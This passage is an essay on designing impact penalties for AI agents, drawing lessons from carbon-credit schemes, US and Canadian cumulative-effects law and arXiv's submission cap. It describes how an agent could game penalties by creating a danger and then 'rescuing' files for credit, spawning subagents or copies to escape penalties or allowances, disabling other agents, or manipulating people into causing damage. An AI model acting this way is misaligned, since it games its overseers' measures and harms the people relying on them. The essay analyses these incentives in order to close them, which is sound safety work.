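Still, a good argument for giving some credit is that it would correct the stepwise baseline's failure with the open front door. Under a signed measure, closing the door earns credit because it saves the vase compared with doing nothing at that moment. This credit cancels the agent's penalty for opening the door. A signed measure would likewise reward the car for braking as it approaches the red light.

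### Rescuing what one has put at risk

Credit is a problem when the agent earns it for undoing something it was never penalized for. Suppose the stepwise baseline uses forecasts that cover only the next hour. At hour 1, the agent changes a setting so that 5 files will be deleted at hour 3. The forecast ends at hour 2, so the agent receives no penalty. At hour 2, the forecast includes the deletion. Doing nothing would now lose 5 files, so the agent earns 5 points by reversing the setting.

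The folder is as it would have been if the agent had left the setting alone. An agent that did this once in each of fifty tasks would collect 250 points without saving any file that was in danger before it arrived. With a forecast that reached hour 3 from the start, the agent would lose 5 points and then get 5 back. If later rewards count slightly less than earlier ones, it would end up just below zero. So the agent gains from this only when the forecast misses the danger at the moment the agent creates it, but training would tend to find such moments.

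This follows from the definitions, but no experiment has shown an agent learning to do it. The factories had a closely related opportunity. They could earn credits by making waste gas and then burning it, and many ran their plants to earn those credits.

Some of the remedies from the credit markets don't work against a manufactured danger. Having someone else write the forecast helps against an inflated baseline, but an independent forecaster at hour 2 would still correctly predict that the setting was about to delete 5 files.

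Checking afterwards works better, as long as the designer chooses the right comparison. A copy of the folder that the agent never touches is a far closer match than any control forest. The 5 files are never at risk in that copy, so the agent earns nothing for rescuing them. A copy made at hour 2 would contain the dangerous setting, so the agent would appear to have rescued the files.

A cut-off date has the same effect as the untouched copy, because the designer values the folder as it was before the agent could have damaged it. It is simpler to apply, since the designer needs only one snapshot. But it doesn't account for later changes by other people, so it suits short tasks better than years of work in the same place.

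Estimating credit conservatively may not remove the incentive to exploit it. If the designer gave only a tenth of the calculated credit, the agent would still earn half a point for each false rescue while losing almost nothing. A 90% cut would also have left an HFC-23 factory with 35 cents of credit per kilogram of product, about four times the cost of destruction. By contrast, if credit is capped at a waste ratio of 1%, a factory already above that ratio gains nothing by raising it. The factory could still make more HCFC-22 than anyone wanted to buy, and the Methodologies Panel warned that a lower ratio might not prevent this if demand fell.

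The fund that Calel suggested also has a version for agents. People who want an agent to protect files can make that its task and reward it for doing the checks they request, such as reviewing the settings once a day, rather than for each file it saves. The agent then gains nothing by putting more files at risk, though it may do the checks carelessly if nobody looks at the results.

For effects outside the task, a refund seems safer than open-ended credit. The agent would receive a charge for each loss it is forecast to cause, and a refund of that charge if it later prevented the same loss. Its refunds could never exceed its charges. With the stepwise baseline and forecasts that reach hour 3, the totals for the shared folder would be as follows.

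| What the agent does after hour 1 | Files at hour 3 | Unlimited credit | Refund only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 85 | −5 | −5 |
| Reverses its own setting | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Cancels the scheduled job | 95 | +5 | −5 |
| Does both | 100 | +10 | 0 |

The refund gives the agent a reason to repair its own mistake but not to cancel the owners' job. It should apply only to losses. If the agent were also penalized for improvements and could get that penalty refunded by undoing them, it would again have a reason to put the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt.

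The designer would need to record which charge belongs to which file. Keeping such a record is easy for a folder but much harder for something like a colleague's trust. And if the forecast misses a danger when the agent creates it, there is no charge to refund, so the agent can't gain from a false rescue but also has no reason to prevent the damage.

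## How to count many small effects together

A refund, like most impact penalties, depends on comparing a world with one agent to a world without it. When many agents work in the same place, this comparison can miss the damage completely. Suppose 60 agents each draw 2 units a day from a source, such as a well or an online service, that fails if the total exceeds 100. The agents draw 120 units and the source fails. If any one agent had done nothing, the others would still have drawn 118 and the source would still have failed. The comparison therefore assigns each agent an impact of zero, although together they caused the failure.

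An effect is overdetermined when it has more causes than are necessary to produce it. The table shows how strangely the usual comparison behaves near the threshold, assuming a 100-point penalty for losing the source.

| Agents drawing | Total drawn | Source | Penalty per agent, compared with a world without it | Sum of those penalties | Equal share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | Survives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
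| 51 | 102 | Fails | 100 | 5,100 | 1.96 |
| 52 | 104 | Fails | 0 | 0 | 1.92 |
| 60 | 120 | Fails | 0 | 0 | 1.67 |

With 51 agents, each one could have saved the source by stopping, so each is penalized for the whole loss. Adding one more agent reduces every penalty to zero. An agent in the group of 51 could therefore avoid its penalty by starting a subagent that draws another 2 units.

The stepwise baseline doesn't fix this. If the agents draw one after another, the 51st breaks the source and receives the full 100-point penalty, while the other 59 receive none. If the baseline includes a forecast of what the others will do next, even the 51st receives almost no penalty, because the 52nd would have broken the source a moment later. Armstrong and Levinstein deliberately used the same gap in their example of two AIs aiming a laser at an asteroid.

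### Four ways to count the loss

The simplest fix is to calculate the penalty before anyone knows where the limit is. Suppose the limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 200 units. Each draw of 2 units then raises the chance of failure by one percentage point, so each agent's penalty is 1 point. The 60 penalties add up to 60 points, which equals the expected loss, because a total draw of 120 units has a 60% chance of exceeding the limit. This works only while the agents are uncertain. An agent that knows the limit is 100, and that the others will exceed it anyway, again expects to make no difference, so a better model of the world can make an agent more careless.

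A designer could instead judge the whole group against a world in which none of the 60 had acted. This gives the right total of 100 points, but the designer still has to decide how to divide the penalty among the agents. If every agent receives all 100 points whenever the source fails, an agent can't avoid the penalty by stopping, because the other 59 still break the source, but it can by switching off ten of them. This brings back the incentive to interfere.

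Dividing the loss equally among the agents that drew from the source works better, but it can leave them stuck with a poor outcome. Suppose each draw earns an agent 1.8 points. If all 60 agents are drawing, each agent's share of the loss is 1.67 points, less than it earns, so no agent has a reason to stop. If only 50 are drawing, a 51st agent's share would be 1.96 points, so no other agent has a reason to join. Both situations are stable, but the agents gain 90 points in total when 50 draw and only 8 when all 60 do.

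Equal shares also seem unfair when some agents draw far more than others. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, assigns each agent a share of the loss equal to the fraction of possible arrival orders in which that agent's arrival breaks the source. Suppose three agents draw 60, 50 and 10 units. The source fails once the two larger ones have both arrived, so the rule assigns 50 points to each of them and none to the smallest. Dividing the loss in proportion to use would assign the smallest about 8. Shapley shares always add up to the actual loss, but calculating them requires knowing what each combination of agents would have done to the source. Sixty different agents have more than a billion billion combinations, nearly all of which never occur.

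An allowance avoids these calculations because no agent needs to know what the others would have done. The designer gives each agent 1.67 units, or lets agents claim from a common total until it runs out, as factories do under the Clean Air Act. But if each task needs 2 units, equal allowances stop all 60 agents from working, even though the source could have supported 50. If another ten agents arrive, the designer has to cut everyone's allowance or the total will exceed the limit again.

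### When people respond to the agent

These calculations assume that the agents act independently. Alexander Turner, writing as turntrout, tried to isolate the effects one agent is responsible for when other people see what it does and respond. He wanted to prevent interference, which he called clinginess. In his opening example, an agent could cause a small forest fire in California by lighting it, persuading someone else to light it, unintentionally provoking someone into lighting it, or setting off a long chain of accidents. In each case the fire happens only because the agent acted, so a plain comparison with inaction doesn't distinguish between them.

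Turner assumes that the agent can identify everyone relevant and predict perfectly what they will do. If the agent makes a single choice, comparing it with doing nothing is enough. Over several turns, though, people may change their plans after watching the agent. Suppose a robot tidies a desk, and this inspires a colleague to throw out some old papers. The papers would have survived if the robot had done nothing, so the same comparison attributes their loss to the robot.

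His first correction is to imagine the robot doing nothing while the colleague behaves as if the robot had tidied the desk. The papers end up in the bin in both worlds, so the robot isn't responsible for them. But this fails if the robot's action made the other person's action possible. In Turner's example, the agent pushes a vase to the left, which lets a person break it. In the imagined world the person tries to break the vase but can't, because it never moved, so the agent is penalized for the person's decision.

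Turner's final version goes through the plan one turn at a time. On each turn, the agent works out which effects happen only if it acts on that turn. It is penalized only for those that also occur, at the same time and in the same way, in the actual outcome. Without this second condition, an agent could be penalized for breaking a vase that it pushed off a table and then caught, because the vase would have broken if the agent had stopped halfway through the plan.

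Requiring an exact match also prevents an agent from excusing damage it causes on the grounds that a disaster would have happened anyway. If an asteroid is about to hit the Earth, the agent can't destroy a city first and call the loss inevitable. But the rule doesn't help with 60 simultaneous draws, because the same source fails at the same moment whether or not any one agent takes part.

Turner himself points out a more serious loophole in the method. An agent that is never penalized for what other people do can threaten or manipulate them into doing the damage. The plain comparison has the opposite fault, because an agent penalized for everything others do in response has a reason to restrict them. Turner saw no way to separate ordinary influence from coercion without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable. He suspected that any better method would either limit what the agent can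 know in the counterfactual or use something equivalent to the Shapley value. The Shapley value alone wouldn't solve the problem, since someone would still have to decide whether a person acting at gunpoint counts as a separate contributor.

### Fifty years of cumulative effects in American law

American environmental review has a similar problem with projects that each do little damage. Their combined result, together with what is already there, is called a cumulative effect. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether the government had to write one environmental statement for coal development across the Northern Great Plains, a region that covers parts of four states. The Court held that it did not, because nobody had proposed a plan for the whole region. But it added that an agency reviewing several related proposals at the same time must consider their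 combined effects on a region.

That left out projects that arrive one after another. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that wrote the government-wide rules for review, filled the gap in 1978. Its definition of cumulative impact added a project's effects to those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever carried them out, including "individually minor but collectively significant actions". Under this definition, an agency reviewing the 60th draw from a source also had to consider the first 59.

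From 1978 to 2020 and again from 2022 to 2024, the council required agencies to consider cumulative effects (Kranz and Perls, 2025, *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*). The first Trump administration removed the definition of cumulative effects in 2020. The Biden administration restored it in 2022, along with the definitions of direct and indirect effects (Harvard Law School, *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*).

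The council removed the definition again in 2025, when it withdrew all its rules. President Trump had just revoked the 1977 order that directed the council to issue them, according to the White House's *CEQ Fixes Decades-Long Permitting Failure Through Deregulation* (2026). The council also advised agencies to avoid the concept of "cumulative" effects when rewriting their own procedures.

### A railway and the oil it would carry

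In May 2025 the Supreme Court narrowed the scope of review further in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The Surface Transportation Board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The Board had reviewed the line's effects on wetlands, wildlife and air, and noted that the railway would probably lead to more drilling in the basin and more refining on the Gulf Coast. The D.C. Circuit cancelled the approval because the Board hadn't fully analysed the drilling and refining.

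All eight justices who took part voted to reverse. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, held that the National Environmental Policy Act concerns the effects of the project under review. Those effects count even if they appear far away or much later, as when run-off from a construction site kills fish many miles downstream. But an agency need not study a separate project, such as a housing development near a new highway, even if that project is foreseeable and would not exist without the highway. He also held that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable choice about where one project ends and another begins.

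Justice Sotomayor and two colleagues reached the same result on a narrower ground. Railways generally have to accept any lawful cargo, so in the justices' view the Board could not reject the line over what others would do with the oil. Studying harm that the Board had no power to act on would not have improved its decision.

The Board had estimated that the extra oil could produce between 0.04% and 0.1% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. A thousand sources at the upper figure would account for all global emissions, though it would be easy to dismiss any one of them as tiny.

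*Seven County* was about projects that the railway might encourage, not about adding the railway's own pollution to what is already in the air. Kranz and Perls still think the Court's emphasis on the "proposed project" may mean that the statute doesn't require cumulative analysis. They also warn that the ruling makes it harder to distinguish separate projects from unlawful segmentation, where an agency splits one project into small pieces so that each seems harmless.

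Individual agencies now have much more freedom to decide whether to study cumulative effects. Columbia Law School's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* reports that in February 2026 the Department of the Interior removed over 80% of its own rules on environmental review, including the requirement to analyse cumulative effects, and put its policies in a handbook. Someone who wants to force an agency to study cumulative effects can no longer use the 1978 definition and would have to rely on the statute, the agency's remaining rules and older court decisions.

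### A treaty right worn down by permits

A Canadian court has gone much further and held a government liable for the combined effects of many projects. The Blueberry River First Nations live in northeastern British Columbia. Devlin and Eidse-Rempel explain in *Case Brief* that their ancestors joined Treaty 8 in 1900, and that the treaty protects their rights to hunt, trap and fish. Over the following century, the province authorised logging, oil and gas wells, dams and farms across the area. Giltrow (2022), one of the community's lawyers, writes in *Court Remedy Enables Reconciliation* that the community had warned the government about the combined effects for more than 20 years before suing.

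*Treaty Rights, The "Taking Up" Clause, and Cumulative Effects* summarises the province's two main arguments at the 160-day trial. The province argued that the treaty expressly allowed the government to take up land for other uses, and that Blueberry's members could still exercise their rights in a meaningful way. The first argument resembles an authorised-conduct baseline, in which a permitted clearing counts as no effect. The second would have excused any loss that stopped short of destroying the right.

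In *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021), Justice Burke of the Supreme Court of British Columbia compared the Blueberry River First Nations' present ability to hunt, fish and trap with the way of life that their treaty had promised to protect. She rejected two other baselines, untouched wilderness, because the treaty allowed some development, and the land as it stood before the latest permit. The province could take up land, but not so much that it significantly diminished the treaty rights.

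Burke found that 73% to 85% of the area Blueberry claimed was within 250 metres of a disturbance, and 84% to 91% was within 500 metres (quoted in West Coast Environmental Law, 2021). These figures are much larger than the share of land that anyone had cleared. Parallel roads 10 metres wide, with 500 metres between them, cover only about 2% of the land, yet no point is more than 250 metres from a road. If animals avoid roads, or hunters avoid shooting near them, distance is a better guide to the total loss than cleared area. A reviewer who looked only at the cleared area for one road at a time would find almost no effect.

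Burke concluded that the province had infringed the treaty, without adequate justification, by permitting the cumulative impacts of development. According to Terry, Fortier and colleagues (2021), in *B.C. Supreme Court rules that cumulative effects of industrial development infringed treaty*, this was the first time a Canadian court had based such a finding on decades of policies and permits instead of one project. Burke ordered the province to negotiate with Blueberry over ways to manage the cumulative impacts (Hamilton and Ettinger, 2021, *Blueberry River First Nation and the Piecemeal Infringement of Treaty 8*).

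The province did not appeal. In January 2023 the two sides signed an agreement that limits new disturbance from oil and gas to 750 hectares a year in the claim area, reduces logging and creates a $200 million fund to restore the land. The remedy for many small effects therefore combined a yearly allowance for new disturbance with repair of the damage done under earlier permits.

Burke never had to divide the damage among the companies, because the province had approved all of it. A company that runs many agents in one shared folder is in much the same position as the province. It decides how many agents to start and what each may do, so it can be responsible for the total even if no single agent's penalty shows a loss. The comparison fails when the agents belong to different companies and nobody controls access to what they share.

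### Cost, delay and other people's acts

Critics of wide cumulative review object first to the time and paperwork it takes. The Board's statement on the Utah railway ran to more than 3,600 pages with its appendices, and litigation had kept construction from starting three and a half years after approval. Kavanaugh argued that courts had encouraged such length and delay by demanding ever more analysis, and that opponents had used environmental review to delay even wind and solar farms. Congress had already set limits in 2023, normally 150 pages and two years for a full statement. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, similarly argues that strict courts had turned a duty to write a report into an obstacle that often ended projects.

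Kavanaugh also objected to making a modest project a "scapegoat" for everything that follows from it. He thought other agencies would review the wells and refineries. Kranz and Perls reply that he gave no evidence for this, and that review may miss more projects as Congress and agencies create exemptions. The total effect might go unexamined if every reviewer assumes that someone else will examine it.

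The argument that counting small effects takes too much effort is weaker for agents. A program can update a running total of deleted files or requests to a service after every action with very little computation. Predicting how each person will respond to an agent still takes a lot of work, but the total doesn't require those predictions.

The argument about blame is stronger, because a penalty for other agents' requests may give an agent a reason to block those requests. However, an agent can take account of the existing load without being penalized for it. If others have already drawn 98 units from the source, the next agent should learn that only 2 remain, but it shouldn't lose points for the 98 that others drew.

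### Two papers a month

arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for a journal, had to deal with a cumulative effect of AI in 2026. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, as Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reported. The last total produced almost 9,000 support tickets for its staff and volunteer moderators. That is about one ticket for every four or five papers, so removing any single paper would have made no noticeable difference. Together, the submissions overwhelmed the moderators.

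Before AI, most people submitted few papers to arXiv because each took a long time to write, and moderators dealt individually with the small number who submitted far more. AI tools removed that limit. According to Gault (2026), arXiv reported more "thin papers of narrow scope", and Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said a fairly small proportion of authors were taking up much of the moderators' time. Other authors' papers could wait days or weeks as a result.

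arXiv had already tried judging people one at a time. In January it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submitted careless AI-written work. On 1 October it turned to an allowance, limiting each submitter to two papers a month and three active submissions at once. Boboris called this a stopgap while arXiv improved its tools and worked out what a reasonable limit should be.

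A limit like this also restricts people whose papers cause no trouble. Avasthi (2026), a scientist, objected that it ties the pace of published research to how much time volunteers have, when a researcher with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days. Rejected papers count towards the limit too. This is a real drawback, but moderators' time was already scarce before the limit, and the heaviest users left less of it for everyone else.

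The cap also applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors. The blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get round it by taking turns to submit. An AI agent with a personal allowance could do the same much more easily by starting copies of itself. To prevent this, a designer would have to set a single allowance that covers the agent and everything it starts.

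Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October. As few as 21,076 people could have sent these at two papers each, so a limit per person does not guarantee any particular total. But the record doesn't show that the cap had no effect. October has one more day than September, and submissions per day rose by only about 1%, while submissions had grown by nearly 3% a month on average over the previous two years. One month is too short to separate the cap's effect from ordinary variation, and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the cap.
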